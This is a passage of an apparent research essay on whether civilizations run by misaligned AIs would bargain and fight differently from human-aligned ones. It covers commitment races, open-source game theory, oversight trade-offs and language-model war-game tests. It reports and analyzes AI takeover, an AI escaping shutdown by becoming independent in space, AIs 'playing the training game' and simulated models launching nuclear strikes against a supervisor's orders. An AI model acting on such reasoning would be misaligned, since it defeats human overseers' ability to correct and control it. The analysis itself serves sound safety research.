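B can avoid this by revealing everything only after A has bound itself to a fair division and to leaving the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that parties that can disclose conditionally like this always have an efficient agreement open to them. They may still fail to reach one, because there may be many such agreements and they may not settle on the same one.

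Each AI could place a copy of itself in a sealed computer, where the copies would read each other's code and send out only the facts both sides had agreed to reveal. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the computer would erase its contents. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes a hypothetical human equivalent, in which generals tour each other's bases after taking a pill that controls what they will remember. No such pill exists, but deleting a copy of an AI is easy.

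Peace is also easier to reach when each side knows what it wants. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) models two parties who escalate until one concedes or disaster strikes. A peaceful end is more likely when the parties have more accurate information about what the prize is worth to them. It would therefore be less likely for a population that disagrees about the value of a border region, or for an AI that poorly understands its own goals.

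### Programs that read each other

A neighbor also needs to know what a civilization will do after the inspectors leave. For example, two evenly matched civilizations might each choose between keeping the peace and launching a surprise attack. Each gets 0.5 if both keep the peace and 0.4 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 0.7 and its victim gets 0.1. Whatever the other does, each does better by attacking, so without binding promises both attack. This is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a failure to commit.

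*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explains that a promise to keep the peace works if it depends on the neighbor doing the same. An unconditional promise doesn't help, because the neighbor can then attack and get 0.7. The paper mentions an agreement among some American states to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote. The agreement takes effect only once enough states have joined, so no state has to go first.

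Computer programs that can read each other's code can make such promises precisely. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates only if its counterpart's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and neither side gains by submitting a different program. But changing a single character would end the cooperation, and civilizations from different planets are very unlikely to have written the same code.

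A more robust program searches for a proof, up to a set length, that its counterpart will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two such programs cooperate with each other if the length limit is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Roughly, if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement itself. Here, a proof that both programs cooperate would make both cooperate, so the system can prove that they do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked version of the mathematics behind such programs.

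They also studied programs with only partial information about each other, which is closer to what two civilizations would have. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency made more cooperation sustainable. It also led to more cooperation when high-scoring strategies became more common over time. Even imperfect inspection can therefore help, at least in a game where the only danger is betrayal.

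Programs can also simulate each other instead of searching for proofs. To stop two simulations from running forever, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that occasionally cooperates outright and otherwise simulates its counterpart and copies what it does. If the program cooperates outright 1 percent of the time, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 steps on average. DiGiovanni and Clifton extended this design to parties with secrets, but their version leaves a small loophole. At the same 1 percent rate, a cheat could gain at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

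Reading unfamiliar code is difficult in practice. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analyzing an opponent's code was so unreliable in a 2013 tournament that the top finishers ignored it. Language models have done better. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they wrote programs that parsed an opponent's code and adapted to it, though those programs were tiny compared with an AI that could lead a civilization.

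### Building a joint successor

Clifton mentions a more drastic way to keep a treaty. The two sides design a new AI together, give it the treaty as its goal and hand control to it, which is sometimes called a value handshake. Neither side then has to trust the other's future intentions.

Civilizations that build a joint successor would have to define its mixture of goals carefully. If the successor of Scott Alexander's paperclip and thumbtack AIs values each paperclip at 0.6 and each thumbtack at 0.4, and both need the same amount of metal, it will make only paperclips. They can avoid this by multiplying the goals instead of adding them. A successor that maximizes *P*<sup>0.6</sup> × *T*<sup>0.4</sup>, where *P* and *T* are the numbers of paperclips and thumbtacks, uses 60 percent of the metal for paperclips and 40 percent for thumbtacks. A joint successor could also enforce the lotteries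 that risk-seeking civilizations need, because the loser would have no fleet of its own to fight with.

The handover could be dangerous, but the two sides can do it in stages. Suppose each has 100 equally powerful warships and transfers them ten at a time. If B keeps its first ten, it has 100 ships against A's remaining 90 and the successor's ten, so it gains no advantage. If B concealed 20 extra ships from the start, it ends up with 20 against the successor's 200. Modest cheating therefore gains B little, as long as the successor enforces the treaty. A secret flaw in the successor would be much more serious, since whoever planted it might seize everything at once. Each side would therefore have to check the successor's mind, which the other had helped to design.

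### What inspectors could miss

All these methods require each side to show that the code it has shared actually governs its behavior. A civilization could present a peaceful AI for inspection while a different one commanded its fleet. If it owned a million galaxies, it could open 99.9 percent of them to inspectors and still have 1,000 left to hide its reserves in.

Even honest disclosure could fail to convey an AI's intentions. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that a neural network's commitments may be implicit in its many internal numbers. They add that independently trained AIs may not understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated, which developers on different planets could not have done. Clifton's point that it might take resource-intensive simulations to learn a complex civilization's willingness to fight also applies here.

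An imperfect inspection can still be useful. If one civilization in ten hides a fleet, and inspectors find 90 percent of hidden fleets, a clean report lowers the chance of a hidden fleet from 10 percent to about 1 percent. Whether that is low enough depends on what the fleet could do.

Decisions made early in a civilization's history could also rule out these tools. An AI that won an early race partly by being opaque may have built everything since on the same design. People who feared losing control of their AI might have forbidden it to send copies of itself abroad or to design a successor, and the sealed computer and the value handshake each require one of these. A misaligned AI wouldn't face such bans, though it might still refuse to let a copy out for fear that a stranger would learn how to defeat it. Misaligned civilizations may therefore find it easier to prove their intentions, but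 this assumes that human-aligned civilizations would keep the bans long enough for them to matter, which is only a guess.

### When commitment causes war

Partly believable threats can do more damage than either empty or certain ones, which is one way to understand Clifton's warning about partial improvements in credibility. For example, the threatener described earlier might demand 0.1, knowing that it loses 0.01 if it punishes a refusal. It has to guess how much the target minds the harm, with every value up to that of a whole region equally likely.

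| Chance that the threatener follows through | Target gives in | Average harm to the target per threat |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Never | None, since nobody bothers to threaten |
| 11% | 9% of the time | 0.045 |
| 50% | 80% of the time | 0.010 |
| 100% | 90% of the time | 0.005 |

Threats become worthwhile for the threatener just above 10 percent, where they do the most harm because nearly every target refuses. Making a civilization's commitments more reliable could therefore increase the harm from threats before reducing it.

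Perfectly reliable commitments can also lead to war if both sides make them. Suppose each civilization either commits to holding firm or stays free to yield, without knowing what the other has chosen. Their choices lead to the following payoffs.

| | Rival yields | Rival holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Hold firm | 0.8 | 0 |
| Yield | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If the rival is firm with probability *q*, holding firm is worth 0.8 × (1 − *q*) on average and yielding is worth 0.5 × (1 − *q*) + 0.2 × *q*. Holding firm is better when *q* is below 0.6. If mutual firmness leaves each side with −1 instead of 0, the threshold falls to 0.2.

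In a large population where the more profitable policy spreads, the share of firm civilizations would settle at that threshold. At 60 percent, 36 percent of random meetings would end in war, and each side would lose an average of 0.18 per meeting to war, compared with an even split. At 20 percent, only 4 percent of meetings would end in war, and the average loss would be 0.06, even though each war would be worse. Destructive weapons encourage restraint here, but only if civilizations understand the danger before they commit. If a population settled at 60 percent while war was mild and could not undo its commitments when war became severe, each side would lose an average of 0.54 per meeting.

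### Commitment races

A civilization that can show it has bound itself before its rival decides gets 0.8, because the rival then prefers 0.2 to nothing, so both want to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents who choose actions purely for their expected consequences are prone to such races. They will bully anyone who seems likely to give in, and give in to anyone who has credibly committed to hurting them.

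Being first in this sense means committing before learning what the other side has committed to, regardless of who commits earlier in time, because an agent that already knows the other's commitment will adapt to it. The race therefore rewards agents for committing while they are still ignorant. Two civilizations could take part in it millions of years before they met, each binding itself based on guesses about the other.

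Kokotajlo describes two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying severely but have slightly different ideas of what counts as a fair demand. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war. For example, one AI might define fairness by Nash's formula and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to gain.

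The disagreement can be tiny. In the running example, a civilization with square-root utility bargains with a risk-neutral neighbor. Nash's formula gives the neighbor 0.6150 of the region, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it 0.6133. If the neighbor insists on 0.6150 and the risk-averse civilization won't concede more than 0.6133, they fight over about 0.17 percent of the region.

Civilizations can make such clashes less disastrous. Clifton points to a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which an agent usually accepts somewhat unfair demands, but refuses just often enough that the other side gains nothing by making them. In this example, the cautious civilization would have to refuse only about 0.8 percent of the time. Clifton also suggests backup commitments, so that if the two sides' first demands are incompatible, they try a second bargaining procedure, then a third. The renegotiation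 clauses discussed in connection with threats work similarly. A compulsory waiting period, during which either side could withdraw its commitment, might also help, though it could set off new races.

It is unclear whether artificial superintelligence (ASI) could easily solve the problem of commitment races. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an AI could escape the race by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the solution could stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster.

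Another objection is that costly fights and carried-out threats are fairly rare among humans. Kokotajlo replies that humans find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI can just change its code, and that a powerful AI may worry less about retaliation or its reputation. He is not certain that commitment races are a big problem. But he worries that people could align an AI with their values, see it drawn into fights with many other value systems, and wish they had built a paperclip maximizer instead.

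### One mind or many

A misaligned AI that has taken control of its planet may be a single agent, or many copies with the same goal. It could sign a treaty without consulting anyone and carry it out everywhere, but it could also commit to a reckless threat just as quickly.

A human-aligned civilization would probably contain many people with conflicting wishes, each of whom might have their own AI. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* (x-risk means existential risk) argues that such AIs would act on their owners' conflicting intentions faster than any existing human procedure could resolve the conflicts. A neighboring civilization could reach an agreement with one faction and be attacked by another.

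The effect of factions depends on who can start a war. If ten independent powers each have a 99 percent chance of respecting a border, there is nearly a 10 percent chance that at least one of them violates it. If all ten must approve any attack, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of approving, the attack goes ahead about 11 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent under a single ruler who is just as willing.

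Misaligned civilizations could have factions too. Several AIs with different goals might have seized power together, or copies of one AI might have developed different goals. Still, a misaligned civilization seems more likely than a human-aligned one to be united and to act quickly. If human-aligned civilizations are slower, they would be at a disadvantage in a commitment race, but they would also have more time to notice that the race is a mistake.

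### Does human oversight weaken promises?

People might want the power to overrule their AI when a war is about to start. In the firmness game, this power makes the AI's commitment less intimidating. A rival that also holds firm gets 0.8 if the people back down and 0 if they don't, while yielding gives it 0.2. It therefore does better by holding firm if it expects the people to back down more than 25 percent of the time. An AI that foresees this has no reason to commit, so there is no war, but its civilization gets only 0.2. If mutual firmness gave each side −1 instead of 0, the rival would do better by holding firm only if it expected the people to back down more than two-thirds of the time.

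The freedom to reconsider also weakens promises of peace. In the earlier example of a power shift, A expected 0.4 from attacking before B became stronger. Suppose B promises A half the region forever. If B's people later broke the promise, A might have to settle for as little as 0.08, which is what it could then expect from war. If A thinks the chance of a broken promise is more than about 24 percent, it does better to attack now.

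Human oversight of an AI can prevent rash threats, but it can also undermine treaties. People could get more of the benefit and less of the harm by choosing carefully what to control. If they must approve every attack but can't cancel a treaty on their own, their civilization's threats become less credible and its promises of peace become more credible. But retaliation would also need their approval, which might encourage an aggressor who expected them to refuse.

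### Wars that the people in charge would reject

An AI's human principals can prevent a war only if the AI consults them in time. A conflict is *unendorsed* if they would not have approved of it, after careful reflection, at the time they deployed the AI. An intent-aligned AI could cause such a conflict if it lacked a skill needed for keeping the peace, or misread its principals' preferences, and consultation failed to correct the mistake.

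An AI could be excellent at engineering but poor at reasoning about commitments, since it gets little practice at this from ordinary problems. Or it might see the value of being transparent but be unable to, because its developers had locked in an opaque design.

An AI could misjudge how bad its founders would consider a war. In the running example, founders with square-root utility would accept any share above 0.2. If their AI took them to be risk-neutral, it would fight rather than accept 0.3, and they would lose a settlement they would have gladly accepted. The AI could also misunderstand how they would want it to approach a difficult bargaining problem, such as which standard of fairness to use.

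People's behavior is an unreliable guide to what they would want on reflection. For example, negotiators often assume that any gain for the other side is a loss for them, even when a deal would benefit both. Clifton warns that an AI that learns from human behavior might fail to correct for such biases, and so be more willing to fight than the people it learned from would want on reflection.

Consulting an AI's overseers could fail if events moved too fast, if a catastrophe had killed them, or if the AI had unintentionally distorted their views so that they now approved of things they would once have rejected. Consultation could also come too late, after the AI had made an irreversible commitment. In a civilization millions of light-years across, an AI at the frontier might wait millions of years for its founders' answer, so it would probably have to rely on old instructions or on a model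 of what they would say.

To reduce these risks, Clifton proposes writing a manual for the overseers of early aligned AIs, explaining which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage and which to prevent. The manual would only have to keep an AI from making catastrophic commitments before it had learned to reason about them well, and wouldn't need to solve every bargaining problem.

A misaligned AI can't misread its principals in this way, because it isn't serving any. But it could lack the same skills, misunderstand its own goals or commit too early, and it would have no outsider to point out the mistake. It isn't clear whether human-aligned civilizations gain more from the chance of outside correction than they lose from the risk that their AIs misread them.

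### Unlike minds

Fearon's theory is also relevant to a possible war on Earth between humans and misaligned AIs of roughly equal power. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that such a war has a significant chance of happening even if both sides act rationally. He names three main causes: disagreement about who would win, shifts in power, and a lack of shared limits that could stop a war from escalating.

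In the running example, the bargaining range disappears if each side thinks it has more than a 62.5 percent chance of winning, because each then expects to get more than half the region from war. Goldstein thinks humans and AIs could easily disagree this much, because they have never fought each other, AI capabilities are hard to measure, and nobody knows how well weapons built for use against one kind of body would work against the other. They might also analyze the same evidence differently, and many humans might be overconfident because they think of AI as a docile tool.

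Power could shift because AIs keep improving, perhaps in sudden jumps. Citing Fearon's later work, Goldstein notes that rational rivals may be able to keep bargaining during a gradual shift, so sudden shifts are more dangerous. Some possible compromises would also shift power. Letting AIs improve themselves a little would make them stronger and able to demand more, while an off-switch would make them weaker if they accepted it.

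Once a war has begun, the two sides may still limit it. Goldstein gives an example in which each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. A side can expect to do better by showing restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Human enemies have sometimes limited wars without discussion by respecting conspicuous boundaries, such as a coastline or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. Schelling called these *focal points*. They usually need symmetry, so that each side can answer a violation in kind. AIs might have no cities, civilians or territory that an enemy could spare in return for their restraint.

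His proposed remedies include better tests of AI capabilities, a cap on how fast those capabilities grow, and a territory for AIs, perhaps in Antarctica. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of publishing a "price list" in advance, which might match each human city to a cluster of AI computers.

Civilizations from different planets would have no history of fighting each other, might have unfamiliar weapons, and might reason in very different ways. These differences don't depend on alignment, since an AI that faithfully served an alien species could be as strange to humans as one that had escaped its makers' control. Power shifts may matter less if mature civilizations end up with similar technology. Gaining territory at the border would also be less likely to cause a power shift, because a few disputed galaxies would add little to the strength of a civilization that already had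 a million.

Civilizations would also have territory, which Goldstein's AIs may lack. The surface where their expansions met would be an obvious place to stop. Limits on how they fought might be harder to find, and here alignment could matter. Two human-aligned civilizations would probably both have populations to protect, and each could spare the other's in return for the same treatment. Two misaligned ones might both care mainly about resources, and could agree to leave certain regions intact. If only one side were human-aligned, it would want its people spared but might find no similar population to spare in return. It would then have to offer something else, such as leaving a region of machinery untouched, and the two sides would have to agree on how much machinery a living planet was worth.

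## Whether the differences would last until civilizations meet

Hanson and colleagues estimate that humanity could meet another civilization in 200 million to 2 billion years. Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years. By then, a civilization's AI could have changed so much that it no longer matters whether it once served its makers. But the difference could also last if AIs that seize power are unusual in ways that persist, or if civilizations lock in their values early. Nobody can observe this in advance, so the arguments rest on claims about which AIs would gain power, which would spread, and whether and how an intelligent agent would choose to change itself.

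### What a takeover reveals about an AI

A misaligned AI runs a civilization only if it seized power or somebody gave it power, so the AIs in charge are not a random sample of misaligned AIs. Suppose half of all misaligned AIs are bold and attempt a takeover whenever they have more than a 10 percent chance of success. The other half are cautious and wait for more than a 90 percent chance. Each AI gets one opportunity, and its chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. About 50 percent of the bold AIs and 10 percent of the cautious ones succeed, so about five in six of the AIs that seize power are bold.

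If every opportunity had at least a 95 percent chance of success, both types would take it, and half of the ruling AIs would be cautious. Forethought acknowledges that even very risk-averse AIs might rebel at such odds, so we can learn less about an AI's appetite for risk from a takeover that was almost certain to succeed than from one that nearly failed.

An AI might also gain power without attacking anyone. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes an AI that cooperates with humans while it depends on their industry, and meanwhile builds its own energy supply, computers and factories in space. It escapes the danger of shutdown by becoming independent of the people who could shut it down. An AI could do this without any goodwill if it judged that war would be disruptive and would delay access to resources. An AI that came to power this way would probably be patient,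 and might treat a strong neighbor in the same calculating way.

An AI can also take over out of fear. Saklakov points out that rational humans who expect an AI to turn on them will try to disable it first. An AI that attacks because it expects them to try may not be inclined to fight in general.

A takeover might reveal that an AI is uncooperative as well as bold. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on how far it respects law, property and other people's freedom, and only partly on its long-term goals. If so, a takeover is strong evidence that the AI is uncooperative, but only moderate evidence that its goals are bad. An AI's cooperativeness may matter more to a neighboring civilization than its goals do. Still, an AI that disobeyed makers who never asked for its consent has not necessarily broken a promise,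 and it might keep a treaty it chose to sign.

Selection by takeover applies to people too. Someone who used an obedient AI to seize the world would probably be more callous and self-obsessed than average, and Forethought thinks such a person is more likely than an AI to be vengeful or sadistic. A ruler with no remaining rivals might become kinder, having less to gain by mistreating anyone. Selection by takeover separates misaligned civilizations from human-aligned ones only where the humans kept power by ordinary means, because a dictator who took over with an AI's help has been through a similar selection.

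### Which civilizations expand

Some misaligned AIs would never meet another civilization. An AI that wanted only a high score on its current task would have no reason to travel to other stars. Another might win a war against humans but wreck the power stations and chip factories it needed to survive. The misaligned AIs that reach other civilizations would therefore be more ambitious and competent than misaligned AIs in general.

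A world full of unambitious AIs may still be unsafe. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* discusses AIs whose main goal is to score well or stay in use. These AIs are often easy to satisfy, so a more ambitious AI or person could easily recruit them. An ambitious goal might also need to arise only once, perhaps by chance, to spread to other AIs through shared memory or continued learning.

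Among civilizations that expand, the fastest claim the most space, but small differences in speed matter little. The volume a civilization occupies grows with the cube of its radius, so one that expands 10 percent more slowly than another claims about 73 percent as much space in the same time, if nobody blocks it. Waiting a million years at the start of a billion-year expansion reduces the volume it claims by only about 0.3 percent. A human-aligned civilization could therefore spend a very long time deciding how to treat other civilizations without falling far behind.

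Competition inside a civilization could be much fiercer. Suppose ships take 1,000 years to reach the next star, and some settlers launch new ships 100 years after arriving while others wait 200 years. After a million years, the first group has advanced about 909 stars outward and the second about 833. The settlers at the frontier, where the civilization would meet others, all belong to the first group. Robin Hanson argued in 1998 that, without property rights in unclaimed territory, the leading colonists would come to value mainly whatever kept them in the lead.

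Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that selection for fast expansion would change values less than one might expect. People who wanted the universe to contain many happy lives could expand almost as fast as people who cared only about expansion, because they could claim territory first and build happy societies later. Selection would then favor patience, which either kind of civilization could have, and leave final goals mostly unchanged.

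If frontier competition changed values, it would probably make cautious civilizations less cautious. Settlers who want as many stars as possible value each one about equally, so they are risk-neutral, which narrows the bargaining range. Settlers who worry about causing suffering might also pause more often and fall behind, leaving the frontier to people or AIs with fewer scruples.

A civilization can stop this process by fixing its values before it expands, or by having a government strong enough to restrain those at its frontier. A single AI could send out identical copies of itself with orders to check one another. A civilization of many people with different wishes might find the process harder to stop, and might not want to bind its descendants. Frontier selection could therefore change human-aligned civilizations more than misaligned ones. It could make the two kinds more alike by removing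 the caution that human values would otherwise supply.

### AIs that rewrite their own goals

An AI normally has a strong reason to keep its goals. A paperclip maximizer, for example, would not turn itself into a thumbtack maximizer, because that would lead to fewer paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality*, argue that dealings with other powerful agents can reverse this incentive. They expect an AI to change its goals if doing so would better serve its old ones. This usually requires that the AI cares how other agents treat it and that they can at least partly observe its goals.

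Suppose an AI offers to help its neighbor later in return for territory now. The neighbor refuses, because the AI would gain nothing by helping once it had the territory. If the AI visibly changes its goals so that it hates breaking promises, the neighbor can accept and both benefit. Acting honest without changing its goals would not work, because the neighbor decides based on what the AI wants.

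Once AIs can do this, they may have little choice but to do it. Reputation counts for less, because an AI that betrays a partner can rewrite itself to win the next one's trust. And an AI that could make itself honest but hasn't done so looks suspicious. A civilization whose past conduct was frightening might face the most pressure to change. Miller and colleagues suggest that other civilizations could later use an AI's treatment of life on Earth as evidence of its values, and that an AI spread over many light-years would find its values hard to hide.

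Honesty can still be a disadvantage. In one of their examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids the surrounding fields if it can't tell which it is. Suppose the AI loses 1 if the castle falls and 0.2 in a raid. If everyone knows the AI can't lie, it will say so when the castle is strong, so its silence reveals weakness, and it loses 0.5 on average. If everyone knows it might lie, it always loses 0.2. An AI with a secret weakness may therefore prefer to keep others unsure whether it is honest.

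The changes can also make war more likely. If two AIs each made themselves hate any share below 80 percent, their commitments would be incompatible. An AI could also give itself a desire for revenge to deter attackers, or a hatred of giving in to blackmail. Blackmail is hard to specify, because it can look much like ordinary trade, such as a barista refusing to hand over a coffee without payment.

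A stranger trick resembles a surrogate goal, except that the AI benefits when its enemies try to hurt it. A paperclip maximizer that expects enemies could make itself detest green paperclips. Enemies who wanted to hurt it would then make green paperclips, which would advance its original goal.

### How far rewriting would make civilizations alike

The more competition an AI faces, the more of its original goal it would give up. An AI with no serious rivals would keep its goal unchanged. Miller and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, in which many AIs with the same technology compete for the resources they need to survive, a slight disadvantage is fatal, and nobody coordinates to limit the competition. They compare it to a starving city in which a magician offers to end hunger forever for the 70 percent of residents who mutilate themselves the most. Nearly everyone either accepts death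 or mutilates themselves almost to the point of death. Similarly, AIs might sacrifice almost everything they originally wanted in order to become better allies and more frightening enemies, and so end up with nearly identical goals.

Two civilizations that each own a million galaxies would not face this kind of pressure over a few border galaxies. They would have reason to become more credible negotiators, but little reason to abandon their main goals. They would also have time to prepare if they could see each other expanding. Suppose both start expanding at the same time and meet 500 million years later. If their frontiers advance at half the speed of light, each civilization could first see the other's expansion from its own frontier about 167 million years before contact. At 90 percent of the speed of light, the warning would be about 26 million years.

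Even intense competition might not produce a single type of AI. Miller and colleagues point out that aggressive and passive AIs could coexist, for the same reason that firm and yielding civilizations did in the earlier firmness game. If chance determines an AI's type, a misaligned AI is no more likely than an aligned one to become aggressive.

Rewriting goals could also blur the line between human-aligned and misaligned AI. If a human-aligned AI wins a neighbor's trust by giving the neighbor's goals half the weight in its decisions, it no longer acts only on what its founders want. The founders might approve of the change, or they might forbid it for fear of where it would lead. Miller and colleagues give an example of how it could go wrong, in which a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI each agree to value both objects equally. A third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens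 war unless they adopt its goals. Both judge the offer by their new goals and accept, because peace will yield so many extra thumbtacks. The paperclip AI ends up hating paperclips, although it agreed to every step.

An AI can guard against this by making itself unwilling to accept any later change that conflicts with its original goals. But the safeguard also shows its allies that its loyalty to them is conditional. They may also fear that the AI has hidden a program that will restore its old goals later. Founders who insisted on such a safeguard would keep their civilization aligned with them, but its neighbors would trust it somewhat less.

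### Why early choices could last

Early mistakes about bargaining could last even after an AI becomes superintelligent. A superintelligent AI will know far more about bargaining than its makers did, which should correct many errors of reasoning. But an irrevocable commitment is meant to hold even if the AI changes its mind, so an AI may carry out a commitment it clearly sees was foolish. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, adds that ordinary progress in AI may not lead to careful reasoning about unfamiliar bargaining methods such as safe Pareto improvements, so an AI might see their value only after a hasty commitment had ruled them out.

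An early AI could commit to working out later what it would have been wise to commit to, and then acting as if it had made that commitment from the start. Such a general commitment would avoid binding it to demands it didn't yet understand. But a rival might not find something so open-ended convincing, and someone would have to think of it before the AI made a worse commitment.

Preferences can also last because an AI judges any proposed change by the preferences it already has. An AI that values revenge for its own sake therefore has no reason to want to stop. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* suggests that developers might still be able to steer a misaligned AI away from spite or a taste for risk if they do so before it starts "playing the training game". An AI that plays this game knows it is in training and gives whatever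 answers score well, regardless of what it wants. Training may then have little further effect on its goals, and any spite it already had could remain as it expands into space.

Caution could also last, depending on its form. Suppose an AI must choose between a certain $40 and a 50% chance of $100. An AI with square-root utility refuses a single gamble but accepts a package of 1,000, because together they are almost certain to pay about $10,000 more than 1,000 certain payments of $40. An AI with the bounded utility function that Forethought recommends refuses the package too. Forethought argues that this preference seems odd but is consistent enough that nobody could exploit it for a guaranteed profit, so an AI that reflected on it would find no contradiction to fix.

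Training might not fully instill this caution. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model to be cautious, its caution carried over only partly to astronomical prizes. An AI whose utility levels off after a few thousand dollars also has little reason to settle a galaxy, so the most durable form of caution may be rare among the AIs that a distant civilization would meet.

Learning can still change values that rest on a mistaken belief. Miller and colleagues give the example of an AI built to maximize the number of souls that reach heaven, which later concludes that heaven doesn't exist. A civilization founded on holy war might make a similar discovery if its rulers let its AI question the beliefs behind the war.

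### The civilization on the other side

Whether an alien civilization's AI serves the species that built it affects how well each side can predict the other. Species that reach the stars have probably all evolved by natural selection and learned to cooperate in large groups, so aliens whose AI served them might share some human traits, such as concern for relatives and a sense of fair exchange, but also a desire for revenge. Misaligned AIs could vary more, since their goals would come from accidents of training. But if frontier competition or self-modification had reshaped them, they might be easier to predict than their makers.

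Human-aligned civilizations and those led by misaligned AI could also get along with different kinds of civilizations. A human-aligned civilization might get along best with compassionate aliens, and a paperclip maximizer with an AI that wanted something made of different materials. Even if both kept their original values forever, neither would be more peaceful in every encounter.

### Cooperating with agents one never meets

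An AI might also keep the peace because of what its choice suggests about other AIs. In the earlier example of two civilizations that could launch surprise attacks, each gets 0.5 if both keep the peace and 0.4 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 0.7 and its victim 0.1. An agent that follows *causal decision theory* considers only what its choice causes, so it attacks. An agent that follows *evidential decision theory* also counts its choice as evidence of what the neighbor will do, if the neighbor reasons in much the same way. With these payoffs, the second agent keeps the peace if it is more than about 86 percent sure that the neighbor will make the same choice.

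*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) analyzes a version in which the agents can never affect each other. The universe may be so large that many similar agents with different values live too far apart to exchange signals. If one of them promotes the others' values, this is evidence that the others are promoting its values too, and all of them can gain.

This could restrain an AI in its dealings with a neighbor. Suppose a paperclip maximizer could gain 0.01 by threatening to create suffering, while distant civilizations that hate suffering could make paperclips worth 0.05 to it. It does better without the threat if giving it up makes those civilizations more than 20 percentage points more likely to make the paperclips. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that such civilizations exist, giving up the threat must raise the chance that they make the paperclips, if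 they exist, by more than 40 points. Treutlein likewise finds, in several simple models, that the gains shrink as agents become less sure that suitable partners exist.

The partners must also settle on a compromise without communicating. Treutlein argues that Nash's bargaining formula could be a natural choice, but shows that it is sometimes unstable because a group of partners can do better by leaving. For instance, civilizations that care about suffering might cooperate only among themselves and offer nothing to the paperclip maximizer, which would then lose its reason to give up the threat.

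The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, considers the broader possibility that powerful civilizations or other beings already have norms that a new superintelligence ought to respect. On this view, it would be unwise, and perhaps wrong, for humans to insist that their own norms prevail whatever the consequences. If advanced AIs could work out such norms, aligned and misaligned ones might follow the same rules when their civilizations meet. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that this reasoning relies on poorly supported assumptions about what advanced AIs would want, whether aliens are rational and expansionist, and whether such different minds would think alike.

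None of this applies to an AI that considers only the effects of its actions. A misaligned AI might have either decision theory, depending on its training. A human-aligned one might inherit its founders' view, and philosophers still disagree about which theory is right. Current models show no sign of agreement. *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* reports a test in which models received written principles based on evidential cooperation and then chose between options such as human welfare and cosmic norms. Some models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, hardly changed their choices, while one set of principles made Gemini 3 Pro 15 percentage points less likely to side with the cosmic norms.

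### When each trait would converge or persist

| Trait | The two kinds would become alike if | The difference would last if |
|---|---|---|
| Appetite for risk | Frontier competition rewards steady growth in both | Each fixes its attitude to risk before it expands |
| Use of threats | Both expect retaliation, or both cooperate with distant agents who hate suffering | Only one has scruples, and competition doesn't remove them |
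| Exposure to threats | Both adopt surrogate goals that their enemies believe in | One still cares about harm that an enemy can easily cause |
| Spite and fanaticism | The hatred rests on false beliefs that the AI corrects | The hatred is a goal in itself, or the rulers forbid correction |
| Commitment | Both can rewrite themselves and let others check the result | Early bans, opaque designs or rash commitments remain in force |

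The ability to make credible promises seems the trait most likely to converge, because it is useful for almost any goal and civilizations have millions of years to develop it. Spite seems the most likely to last where it exists at the start, because a spiteful civilization would not want to lose it. But a trait can last without making misaligned civilizations different from human-aligned ones. If half of each kind began spiteful and stayed that way, learning whether a civilization was human-aligned would not help others predict whether it was spiteful.

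Vulnerability to threats of suffering is more closely tied to alignment. An aligned AI could redirect threats toward something harmless or become better at refusing them. But if its founders care about suffering everywhere, it could not stop caring about suffering without becoming misaligned.

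## What tests of current AI models show

Researchers can test whether today's language models fight, threaten or settle by putting them in charge of imaginary countries or having them divide money with a stranger. The most informative test would put an aligned and a misaligned version of the same model in the same dispute. No published study appears to have done this, so the evidence comes from experiments that each address part of the question.

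### Simulated crises

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make military and foreign policy decisions for imaginary nations. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally chose violence or even nuclear weapons. In 2025, Xu and colleagues got similar results from 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders.

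In a more elaborate test, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announced intention. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, a simulated accident replaced a model's choice with a more violent one.

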